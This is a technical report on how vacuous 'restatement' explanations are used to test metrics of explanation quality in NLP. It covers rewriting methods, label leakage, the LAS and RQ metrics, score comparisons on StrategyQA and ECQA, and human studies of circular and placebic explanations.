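# Vacuous Baseline Explanations as a Test of Explanation Metrics

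## What a vacuous explanation is and how one is built

A vacuous baseline explanation is a sentence that joins a question to its answer without giving a reason for the answer. Researchers in natural language processing use such sentences to test metrics of explanation quality. The sentence clearly explains nothing, so a metric that rates it highly must be measuring something else. In this field, people and language models write short texts that give the reason for an answer. Research papers usually call these texts rationales, but this report uses the plainer word "explanation".

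Explanations are hard to grade because, unlike multiple-choice answers, they have no answer key. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, attribute this difficulty to the variety of reasoning paths that lead to one answer, none of which is definitive. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, collected explanations for about eleven thousand questions and still found it hard to give a single definition of an explanation.

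Comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote is an unreliable way to evaluate it. The comparison usually counts the word sequences the two have in common (the BLEU measure, from machine translation). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried this and gave it up. One annotator's explanation overlapped very little with those of two others for the same example, and the model's explanation overlapped with those two to almost the same degree. Yet when they read the model's explanations, they judged only about a third of them correct, even where the model had the right label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also object that when a model answers incorrectly, an explanation supporting the correct answer will look more like the human one than an explanation supporting the model's actual answer.

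Human judges could read every explanation instead, but they are slow and they disagree. Most metrics therefore hand the reading to a second model.

### Scoring an explanation by the change in a prediction

Write x for the input (the question or text that a model receives), y for the label (the answer or class to explain), r for the explanation and b for the vacuous baseline. An evaluator model f predicts y twice, once from the input and the explanation together and once from the input alone. The score of the explanation is the difference:

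score(r) = Perf[ f(y | x, r) ] − Perf[ f(y | x) ]

Perf stands for any measure of how well the evaluator predicts, such as accuracy or the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to y. The choice of measure affects the size of the gain. Suppose an evaluator gives the right option a probability of 0.4 from the question alone and 0.9 once it has the explanation. The gain in log probability is about 0.81, using natural logarithms. If the right option was already the evaluator's first choice at 0.4, the gain in accuracy is zero.

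Researchers first train the evaluator on examples that each contain an input, a label and an explanation, then apply it to new examples. Hase and colleagues randomly drop either the input or the explanation during training, so that one evaluator can later predict from x, from r or from both. They treat the evaluator as a stand-in for a human observer, and consider an explanation good if it helps the observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. In their version, y is the model's own output, right or wrong. Other metrics use the dataset's correct answer instead, so their scores reflect the task more than the model.

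The formula has no term for reasons. Any text that raises the probability the evaluator assigns to y raises the score, and the simplest such text is one that contains y.

Four datasets supply most of the inputs, labels and human explanations in this work. CoS-E, which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, pairs multiple-choice commonsense questions with crowd workers' explanations, which average about seven words. ECQA, from Aggarwal and colleagues, has explanations of about fifty words for the same questions, with reasons for the right option and against the wrong ones. StrategyQA, which Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, has 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't state the reasoning steps they require, along with the facts that answer them. e-SNLI, from Camburu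 and colleagues, adds explanations to sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A gold explanation is a human explanation that comes with a dataset and serves as the reference for good quality.

### Joining the input to the label

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) define a vacuous rationale as a declarative sentence that combines the input and the label without adding information about why the label goes with the input. Later work follows this definition. Their metric, also called REV, measures how much new information an explanation adds beyond a vacuous rationale.

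Under this definition, whether a sentence is vacuous depends on the particular x and y. "Mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator" explains nothing to someone who asked where to keep mushrooms, but it is a good reason for taking them out of the cupboard. The answer y does not have to be correct. Chen and colleagues build b from either the dataset's answer or a model's, and a wrong answer yields a false sentence that is just as vacuous as a true one.

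For question answering, a vacuous explanation combines the question and its answer into a statement. In Chen and colleagues' example, the question x is "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the answer y is "refrigerator", and the vacuous explanation b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, wrote grammar rules that turn a question and its answer into a statement. Their program parses the question, finds the question word, the main verb and its auxiliaries, restores the word order of a statement and inserts the answer. It gets some small choices wrong that native speakers make easily, such as which preposition to use. For a question about when Madonna was born, it produced "in August 16, 1958". So they also paid crowd workers to write the statements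 or correct the program's drafts, and trained a neural model on the resulting set of about 100,000 questions, answers and statements.

One decision in that data collection is important for vacuous baselines, though Demszky and colleagues collected the data for a different purpose. The workers saw the question and the answer but not the passage containing the answer, because the researchers didn't want the statement to include information that the question did not support. A model trained on these statements therefore learns to join x and y without adding anything.

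Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, then fine-tuned a much larger language model, T5-3B, on the same data. It handles questions that the rules cannot, such as "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where the answer belongs at the end and not in the place of "who". The REV paper uses this rewriter, and Jiang and colleagues use one of the same kind. Rewriters sometimes change the content by mistake, and the sentence is then no longer a pure restatement. For example, the earlier neural model of Demszky and colleagues turned a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall into a sentence saying that Johnson "shot" into it.

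Language inference needs another method, since x is a pair of sentences and y is a relation between them. Chen and colleagues use a template that links the premise to the hypothesis with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", depending on the label, and then pass the result through a paraphrasing model. Their example has the premise "A dog running in the surf", the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach" and the label entailment. After paraphrasing, b is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

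The paraphrasing is meant to keep the evaluator from learning the template. An evaluator that trains on thousands of baselines with only three possible connecting phrases will soon learn that "implies" always goes with entailment. It can then predict the label from that one word without using either sentence, and adding an explanation to b can't improve a prediction that is already certain. Varied wording makes this shortcut harder to learn but can't eliminate it, because "indicates" is close to a synonym of "implies", and any sentence that truly combines x with y must express y somehow.

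Vacuous explanations can also be written without a model. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had already written them by hand for 100 commonsense questions, as a contrast to crowd workers' explanations. For comparison with CoS-E, they inserted the correct option into the rephrased question. ECQA explanations also address the wrong options, so for that dataset they added a second sentence denying each of them. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, the text says that adults use them in their offices and do not use them in a classroom, a desk drawer and so on. This text has the form of an ECQA explanation but gives no reasons, which makes it a harder and probably fairer comparison than a single sentence. Chen and colleagues tried only the single-sentence form and leave the effect of other constructions as an open question.

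Vacuous explanations also appear in datasets without anyone building them on purpose. Camburu and colleagues found that some annotators had copied the whole premise, the word "implies" and the whole hypothesis, which is the REV template before paraphrasing. They considered such explanations uninformative, searched the dataset for near matches to a list of templates, and had the matching 11% of explanations rewritten. Rajani and colleagues blocked explanations that only copied part of the question or the answer options, and deleted those that only said the answer was obvious. A sentence that joins the question to the answer passes both checks. For example, one CoS-E question asked what one waits alongside in a reception area, and the answer was "people". The annotator's explanation was "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area".

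### Label leakage

An explanation leaks the label when it states or paraphrases the label, so that a reader can recover y without following any reason. Every vacuous baseline leaks by construction, and most good explanations leak too, because people who explain an answer tend to mention it. Hase and colleagues test for leakage by checking whether the evaluator can predict y from r alone. By that test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They add that leakage does not make an explanation bad.

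An explanation can be correct without leaking the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and explains equally well why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader given only the explanation could not tell which label it supports.

Sun and colleagues separate leakage from content by classifying the 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set by whether each one gives away the answer and whether it adds background knowledge.

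| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" (7%) | "discount shop retail shop" (45%) |
| Does not leak it | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" (5%) | "This word is most relevant" (44%) |

The remark about Mexico answers a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to find a great cup of coffee. It reveals the answer but also offers a weak reason for it. A vacuous baseline belongs in the top right cell, with the discount shop. The prediction test of Hase and colleagues cannot separate these two cases, because an evaluator may recover the label from either text. Testing whether a metric can separate them requires texts whose content is known beforehand.

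### The control explanations

A control explanation is a text whose worth is known in advance, which the researcher scores to test the metric. The vacuous baseline is one of several controls and is easy to confuse with the others. For example, ECQA includes the question "How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog?", with the label "bark".

| Control | Text | Restates the input | Gives the label | Adds relevant information |
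|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation | (no text) | no | no | no |
| Input alone | "A dog communicates with another dog in some way." | yes | no | no |
| Label alone | "The answer is bark." | no | yes | no |
| Vacuous baseline | "A dog is likely to communicate with another dog with a bark." | yes | yes | no |
| Irrelevant true sentence | "Bark is covering." | no | yes | no |
| Gold explanation | "Bark is the sharp explosive cry of a dog, fox, or seal", then the restatement | yes | yes | yes |
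| Gold with the label appended | The gold explanation, then "The answer is bark." | yes | yes, again | yes |

The empty explanation sets the zero point of the scale, because the evaluator sees only x and the two terms of the formula should cancel. An explanation that only restates the input should also score zero, because the evaluator already has the input. A positive score for it would suggest a problem with the metric.

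Stating the label alone is the purest form of leakage. Jiang and colleagues do this on StrategyQA with the sentence "The answer is True", which is the same for every question with that label. A vacuous baseline is about the question, so it looks much more like an explanation, and on yes-or-no questions it also hides the label rather well. For example, StrategyQA includes the question "Can one spot helium?", with the answer no. A vacuous baseline for it would be "One cannot spot helium", where only the negation reveals the label. For the same question, Geva and colleagues record that helium is a gas with no smell, taste or colour, which supports the answer without stating it.

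"Bark is covering" comes from a knowledge base of general statements. Chen and colleagues drew sentences from it for 250 ECQA labels, choosing ones that contain the label whether or not they are relevant to the question. This one is about trees. Unlike the vacuous baseline, it adds new information, so it can expose a metric that rewards novelty regardless of relevance. A metric that is sensitive to leakage will also reward it for containing the word "bark".

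The last two rows differ only in that Jiang and colleagues append a sentence stating the label to the gold explanation, so any difference between the two scores comes from that sentence. The comparison is most informative on StrategyQA, where they make the gold explanation by joining the recorded facts. For a question about Chuck Norris, these are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. None of them contains the word "True", so the appended sentence introduces a leak. In the dog example, the gold explanation already names the answer twice, so a third mention changes little.

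That example also shows how close a gold explanation can come to a vacuous one. Its second sentence is the restatement, and only the dictionary definition in its first sentence explains anything. Sun and colleagues found that 88% of the explanations in CoS-E's development set add no background knowledge, so the gold explanations in that dataset are a poor guide to what should earn a high score.

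## Why a restatement should score low

The use of restatements to test a metric rests on a short argument:

1. A restatement of a question and its answer gives no reason for the answer.
2. A metric of explanatory quality ranks texts that give no reason below texts that give a good one.
3. The metric under test ranks restatements level with good explanations, or above them.
4. So the metric under test does not measure explanatory quality.

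Only an experiment can show whether a particular metric ranks restatements that highly. The rest of the argument applies to all metrics, and parts of it need qualifying.

### The premises

A restatement only combines the question and the answer, so it gives no reason for the answer. Anyone who has both can write "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" without knowing anything about mushrooms or refrigerators. The sentence logically supports the answer, but only in the way that every statement supports itself, so readers don't learn why the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues therefore require a good explanation to support the answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions from a set of axioms.

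Information theory makes the gap between supporting and explaining precise. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty about the label that remains for a reader who knows the input. The information that a text R adds about the label is then

I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

A reader who has both the question and its restatement has no uncertainty left about the label. The last term is therefore zero, and the restatement adds H(Y | X), the most any explanation can add. With an ideal evaluator, a metric that estimates this quantity must rank the restatement first, perhaps tied with other texts. The quantity measures how well a text identifies the label, and a text can do that perfectly without explaining why the label is correct.

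The second premise applies only where the other texts give good reasons, and most of the human explanations in CoS-E do not. Those in e-SNLI are often no better. Chen and colleagues report that most of them follow a template such as "A implies B". A metric that gives restatements the same scores as such explanations may be correct.

The premise allows some explanations to score below restatements. For the question "Where is there likely to be more than one desk drawer?", one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested answered "desk" and then explained that there is likely to be more than one desk drawer in an office. That explanation supports "office", not the model's answer. A restatement containing "desk" would be empty but would at least point to the model's answer, so a metric can reasonably prefer it. The premise also concerns the order of scores rather than their absolute values,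 because metrics that use accuracy run from −1 to 1 while those that use log probability have no fixed limits. Jiang and colleagues expect a good metric to score a gold explanation about the same with and without an appended label, and to rank both versions above the restatement and the bare label.

The conclusion is a little too strong. A metric's scores might depend on both reasons and leaked labels, with the labels having a much larger effect. Restatements would then tie with good explanations, even though the metric could separate good explanations from bad ones among texts that don't leak the label. The tie shows only that the scores can't be read as measures of explanatory quality, though they may still be related to it.

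### Objections

Some answers are so obvious that an explanation can add little. ECQA includes the question of how a person goes to space, with the answer "space shuttle". The human explanation is that people go to space in a vehicle specially designed for space travel, called a space shuttle. A restatement would hardly be worse. Both texts could deserve a low score, since the best available explanation can still be a poor one, or a high score, if quality means leaving out nothing the reader needs. Either way, the two scores should be about equal, so the question can't provide evidence for or against a metric. This is a reason to run the test on questions that call for facts or reasoning, such as those in StrategyQA, where the argument still holds.

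A restatement can also be useful to a reader who only wants to know what the model answered, since a full sentence is easier to follow than the single word "refrigerator". A restatement is close to ideal when judged by simulatability alone. A metric of how well a text communicates an output should therefore score restatements highly, and the test doesn't apply to such a metric. The same score becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose the better of two explanations or to train a model to explain itself, because a model could then raise its score by repeating its answers at greater length.

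If the label is the model's own output, the restatement accurately reports the model's answer. But it is equally true whether the model reasoned its way to the answer, matched a keyword or guessed. Faithfulness concerns what caused the output, and the restatement gives no information about that because it fits every possible cause. The hardest case for this argument is probably a model that has memorised the answer, because there may be no reasoning to report. Even then, an accurate explanation would mention the memorisation, and the restatement doesn't.

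The last objection is that "vacuous" depends on what the reader already knows. The definition of "bark" in the ECQA explanation is new information for someone learning English but for hardly anyone else. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes this dependence among people judging whether an AI system's solutions were correct. Participants who knew the answer immediately were most accurate when they saw only the solution. Those who could not solve the problem did much better when they also saw the model's reasoning, in full or in summary.

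This objection holds for explanations in general, but the definition of a vacuous baseline assumes a reader who knows the question and the answer, and a restatement adds nothing for any such reader. The value of the gold explanation does vary by reader. An evaluator model that already knows what a bark is may gain nothing from the dictionary definition, and may score it the same as the restatement even if the metric's formula is sound. The objection therefore applies to the choice of evaluator and gold explanations.

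### What failing and passing mean

A metric must score restatements low if it is to measure explanatory quality, but doing so is far from sufficient, because worthless metrics can pass this test too. Human explanations in ECQA are much longer than a one-sentence restatement, so a metric that counted words would correctly score them higher. That metric would probably fail against the longer restatements that Sun and colleagues wrote, which also deny each wrong option. But a metric that counted only words found in neither the question nor its answer options would pass even against those, and it would give its highest scores to long, irrelevant text.

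A better-known test of explanations has the same one-sided logic. It uses saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and computed the maps again with the same methods. A map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network learned, and some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed in this way when only the upper layers were random. This test changes the model to find out whether explanations depend on it, whereas the restatement test keeps the model fixed and changes the explanation to find out whether a metric's scores depend on reasons. A metric could pass the restatement test while rewarding informative explanations that have nothing to do with the model.

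### Whether people see through restatements

The argument takes for granted that a restatement explains nothing. If readers often accept restatements as explanations, human approval is a poor standard for judging metrics, at least without further instructions. Psychologists have studied whether readers do this by using circular explanations, which repeat the fact they are supposed to explain.

The ability to spot circular explanations develops in childhood. In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, eight- and ten-year-olds rated non-circular explanations clearly higher than circular ones on a five-point thumbs scale. Six-year-olds also rated non-circular explanations higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Children's judgments may also depend on who is speaking. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations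 Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that children were split on whether a teacher's circular explanation was good, but mostly judged a voice assistant's to be good.

Adults mark down an obvious circle but are more lenient when a technical word hides it. Earlier experiments had already found that people prefer "because it is a bird" to "because it flies" as an explanation of why something flies. But being a bird is not the same thing as being able to fly, so the preferred explanation was not strictly circular. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, closed this gap by using category names that mean exactly the property in question. They wrote 24 items from biology, chemistry, social science and linguistics, each in three versions. Aslanov and Guerra (2024), in *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge*, used the same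 items again and give this example:

- Explicit tautology: "This atom possesses an electric charge because it is an electrically charged atom."
- Hidden tautology: "This atom possesses an electric charge because it is an ion."
- Proper explanation: the atom has a charge because it has more electrons than protons.

Students in Chile and Russia rated how satisfactory each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Explicit tautologies averaged about 3.2 in Chile and 2.7 in Russia. Hidden tautologies averaged 4.1 in Chile and 4.5 in Russia, and proper explanations averaged 5.5 in both countries. In the follow-up, some students had to choose the right definition of the term just before rating the explanation, and others saw the correct definition on the same screen. The table gives the differences in rating points.

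| Experiment | Participants analysed | Hidden tautology above explicit | Proper explanation above hidden tautology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2023 | 48 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Russia, 2023 | 48 | 1.87 | 0.98 |
| Chile, 2024, chose a definition first | 46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Chile, 2024, saw the definition | 28 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The ranking was the same every time, which supports the idea that texts without reasons should score lower than texts with them. But even explicit tautologies scored well above the bottom of the scale, and hidden ones scored near the middle.

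It is less clear whether knowing the word protects a reader. In the 2023 experiments, students who knew the definitions did not rate hidden tautologies detectably lower than students who didn't. Aslanov and Guerra conclude that any effect is too small to matter, but according to their own simulations, they had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The experiment that displayed the definitions is better evidence, because students still preferred the hidden tautology. One proposed explanation for this preference is that a category name suggests that somebody knows the real cause, or that there is a cause to find. Another is that readers respond to the form of the sentence rather than its content.

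Hidden tautologies also appear in the datasets. ECQA's gold explanation for why monarchy is the form of government most associated with kingdoms begins by defining monarchy as a government "with the monarch at the head". The vacuous baselines in the REV paper are closer to explicit tautologies, but they have no "because", so the ratings apply to them only roughly.

### Empty reasons and trust

A second line of research measures what people do when they hear an empty reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, called such reasons "placebic". In their experiment, an experimenter asked 120 people at a university copying machine to let the experimenter go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some also heard a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small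 if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and big if the experimenter had more.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The study does not prove that any reason works as well as a good one, though popular accounts often cite it as proof. The placebic reason helped only with small favours, where each group had 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, pools the two kinds of favour and gets compliance rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with a real one. The gain from the placebic reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result in two studies of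 42 and 96 people, although the requests differed somewhat from the originals. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. The study also measured only compliance with a request, and someone may well step aside for a stranger without thinking that the stranger has explained anything.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software and did ask participants about the explanations. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real ones, which described how the app used the details and how certain it was. Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree)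 to 5 (strongly agree). The median rating for whether the app's explanations had made the algorithm more understandable was 1 with no explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. Both groups that saw explanations also generally gave higher ratings of trust.

Behaviour followed a similar pattern. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the scenario said that the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten people in each of the other groups did. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe the results without running significance tests. They suggest that user studies should compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation, to show whether a benefit comes from an explanation's content or merely from its presence. The vacuous baseline applies the same reasoning to a metric instead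 of a human reader.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews a study in which placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. In another, such explanations made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with a different sort of placebo. People classified the size of a prediction's error using an AI-written narrative about that prediction, a placebo narrative written for another prediction, or no narrative. Accuracy was 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0% respectively, with no significant differences. Confidence was higher with the right narrative than with none, and the placebo raised it nearly as much, though that increase fell just short of significance. Because the right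 narratives did not significantly improve accuracy either, the experiment can't show that people mistake empty explanations for useful ones. It does suggest that a reader's confidence is a poor measure of what an explanation contributes.

### The instructions to human raters

Researchers usually validate a new metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. In the two papers that rely most on vacuous baselines, the instructions to raters already specified how to score a restatement. Chen and colleagues collected ratings of explanations for 230 ECQA questions, and Jiang and colleagues for 229 StrategyQA questions, both with three crowd workers per explanation. The procedure was almost identical. Raters first decided whether the explanation justified the answer. If it didn't, they gave it −1. If it did, they rated how much information it added "beyond just reiterating what is stated in Question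 and Answer", on a four-step scale from 0 for none to 3 for enough.

Both sets of instructions also include a worked example of an explanation that supports the answer but adds nothing to it. A rater who follows the instructions must therefore give a restatement 0, whatever their own opinion of it. Chen and colleagues left vacuous baselines out of the human evaluation for this reason, noting that they had trained the workers to recognise them. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings only for explanations written by language models. Neither paper reports how people judge the restatements.

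Both papers present agreement with these ratings as support for their metrics. REV ranks four sources of explanations in the same order as the raters do, and RORA's scores correlate moderately with the ratings. The metrics and raters agree partly because the researchers asked people to rate the same quantity that the metrics are meant to estimate. The comparison still has some value, since a metric can fail to track that quantity, and REV's scores barely correlate with the StrategyQA ratings. But agreement with the ratings can't show that information beyond the restatement is what makes an explanation good.

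Chen and colleagues also told raters to ignore wrong answers and logical mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues told them not to judge facts by their own knowledge of the world. An explanation with plenty of new but false information could therefore earn full marks. To find out whether people rank restatements low on their own, researchers would need to use raters without such instructions and include restatements among the texts, as Aslanov and Guerra did with their tautologies.

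## Metrics that reward giving the answer away

Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) and Rationale Quality (RQ), both from 2020, measure how much an explanation improves an evaluator's accuracy. Both can give high scores to texts that only state the answer. RQ has no protection against this, and the protection in LAS often fails.

### The two formulas

For a single example, the gain in accuracy is 1 if the explanation turns the evaluator's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. RQ is the plain average over all N examples, with the dataset's correct answer as y:

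RQ = (1/N) Σ gain

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used this metric in an experiment on models that write an answer and an explanation together. They added random noise to a model's input to test whether its answers and explanations broke down at the same noise level. With enough noise, the answers turned into fragments of the question, which no evaluator could sensibly predict, so they trained their evaluators to predict the correct answers instead. Both evaluators were copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, but only one received the explanations.

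In LAS, y is the model's own output. Hase and colleagues point out that an evaluator can predict this output without a good explanation in two ways: by guessing it from the input, or by reading it off the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy from the input alone deals with the guessing. To deal with leakage, they add three steps:

1. The evaluator predicts y from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking, and otherwise as non-leaking.
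2. The gains are averaged separately, giving LAS₁ for the leaking group and LAS₀ for the non-leaking group.
3. The final score gives both groups equal weight: LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

The equal weights keep the larger group, usually the leaking one, from dominating the score. The number of groups seems to matter little. When Hase and colleagues used a graded measure of leakage and tried between 2 and 100 groups, the score typically changed by less than one percentage point.

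The choice of y matters most when a model answers wrongly. In the desk-drawer question, the model answered "desk" but its explanation pointed to an office. Chen and colleagues report an LAS of −1 and an RQ of 1 for this example, because the explanation led the evaluator away from the model's answer and, presumably, towards the correct one. Restating a wrong answer should instead raise LAS and lower RQ. If the restatement contains the dataset's answer, as in the tests below, both metrics reward the evaluator for finding the same label.

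### What the leakage adjustment corrects

In an invented set of 100 explanations, 90 leak the label and have an average gain of 0.5, and the other 10 don't leak and have an average gain of 0.1. The plain average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, while LAS is ½ (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.30. The adjustment lowers the score by about a third.

But LAS doesn't penalise leakage itself, because the adjustment only changes how much each group counts. If the ten non-leaking explanations had an average gain of 0.9, the plain average would be 0.54 and LAS would be 0.70.

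It also leaves the effect of the leak inside LAS₁. The gain in the leaking group compares a prediction made with the leaked label to one made without it, so the leak can account for the whole difference. Removing its effect would require comparing the explanation with another text that leaks the same label but explains nothing. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) made a similar objection in *Evaluating Explanations* soon after LAS appeared. They found it unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the label. They also point out that an explainer and an evaluator trained together could learn a code that leaks the label and explains nothing, such as a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

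If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty, so LAS₀ is zero divided by zero and LAS is undefined. Reporting LAS₁ alone would give the plain average again, with no adjustment for leakage.

The score is also less reliable when one group is nearly empty. About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so roughly 300 of its 9,824 test examples determine half of the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking example. Hase and colleagues note that their confidence intervals widen when the non-leaking group is very small. In one case, a model's explanations scored 2.7 percentage points, plus or minus 8.6. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, also warn that frequent leakage may cancel out the benefit of averaging the groups.

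The sorting is unreliable. Three of the LAS paper's authors judged leakage in 600 examples in place of the evaluator, T5. They could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. If T5 can't predict the answer from a restatement alone, that restatement goes into the non-leaking group. It may still produce a large gain there, because the evaluator can find the answer once it also has the question.

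When Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that help an evaluator, they added a separate penalty for explanations that were enough on their own for the evaluator to predict the output, instead of relying on this adjustment. In one setting, the penalty reduced the share of explanations that leaked the output from about 86% to 75%. Its effect on LAS was less clear because only one of four changes was statistically significant.

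### Scores for vacuous explanations

Chen and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2022, on ECQA, using T5 Large as the evaluator. They describe the LAS and RQ scores of vacuous explanations as "quite high", but both metrics still ranked the human explanations highest, so neither strictly failed the test. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the metrics can't measure how much information an explanation adds.

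Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with more controls, a second dataset and the smaller T5-Base as the evaluator. This time, restatements outscored gold explanations in three of the four comparisons.

| Explanation | LAS, StrategyQA | RQ, StrategyQA | LAS, ECQA | RQ, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.024 | 0.138 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Gold with the label appended | undefined | 0.406 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
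| Vacuous baseline | 0.131 | 0.376 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Label alone | undefined | 0.406 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

The clearest failure is on StrategyQA, where the gold explanations give facts but don't state the answer. The restatement scores almost three times as high as the gold explanation on RQ and more than five times as high on LAS. Adding a sentence such as "The answer is True" to the gold explanation also nearly triples its RQ. LAS is undefined for both texts that contain this kind of sentence, because the evaluator can always get the label from them. On ECQA, where the answer differs from question to question, LAS is defined for the bare label, presumably because the evaluator sometimes failed to recover the answer without seeing the question.

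The two texts that state the label outright have the same RQ on StrategyQA, which suggests that the evaluator answered every question correctly once it had the label. If so, its accuracy was about 59% from the question alone, 73% with the gold facts and 97% with the restatement. The gold facts may score low partly because the evaluator has to combine several of them to reach the answer, which a model as small as T5-Base may do badly. A stronger evaluator could narrow the gap by using the facts better, but it should still give the restatement a high score.

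RQ still carries some information about quality. Jiang and colleagues also scored explanations that four language models wrote for StrategyQA, and RQ ranked the models in the same order as human raters did.

| Source of the explanations | Human rating (−1 to 3) | RQ | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.316 | 0.161 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.311 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.071 | 0.027 |

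But the vacuous baseline's RQ of 0.376 is higher than that of any of the four models. A developer who used RQ to choose between GPT-4's explanations and restatements would choose the restatements. LAS reverses the order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the restatements' LAS of 0.131 is higher than that of Llama 2 7B's explanations.

On ECQA, LAS ranks the bare label first, the restatement second and the gold explanation last, which is almost exactly the wrong order. But in an earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues, LAS ranked gold explanations first on the same dataset. The results may differ because the comparisons used different evaluators, and LAS is sensitive to that choice. Hase and colleagues found that human explanations for language inference scored 4.3 percentage points with T5-Base but −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large.

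On ECQA, RQ scores the gold explanation slightly above the restatement, at 0.425 against 0.402, so it passes this narrow comparison, as it did in 2022. The difference amounts to about 50 of the 2,194 test questions, and the restatement gets 95% of the gold score. RQ also scores the bare label above the gold explanation, so it can't be responding mainly to reasons.

A metric that detected only leakage could also give the gold explanation its small lead. ECQA explanations usually name the right option more than once and reject the wrong ones, so they give the answer away at least as thoroughly as a restatement does. By the same reasoning as for StrategyQA, the evaluator's accuracy was about 57% from the question alone, 97% with the restatement and 99% with the gold explanation, so the gold explanation had little room to score higher than the restatement.

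Both metrics also give zero to many explanations because the evaluator can already answer the question without them. Chen and colleagues scored 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for commonsense questions and found that 56% had an LAS of zero and 60% had an RQ of zero. A zero can mean that the explanation is useless or that the question was easy. For example, the human explanation of how people travel to space scores zero on both metrics.

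Human ratings might not expose the problem. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well explanations supported the answer. LAS did not correlate well with these ratings, and their best predictor was whether the evaluator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. But leaking explanations scored only slightly higher on the commonsense questions, averaging 2.58 against 2.44 for non-leaking ones. Most good explanations leak, so the raters were not necessarily rewarding leakage itself.

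### The case for scoring the label highest

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite view and treats these metrics as measures of how consistent an explanation is with the model's answer. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so *FRAME* requires a good metric to give the bare label the highest score. Under this requirement, the result that counts against RQ in the table above would count in its favour.

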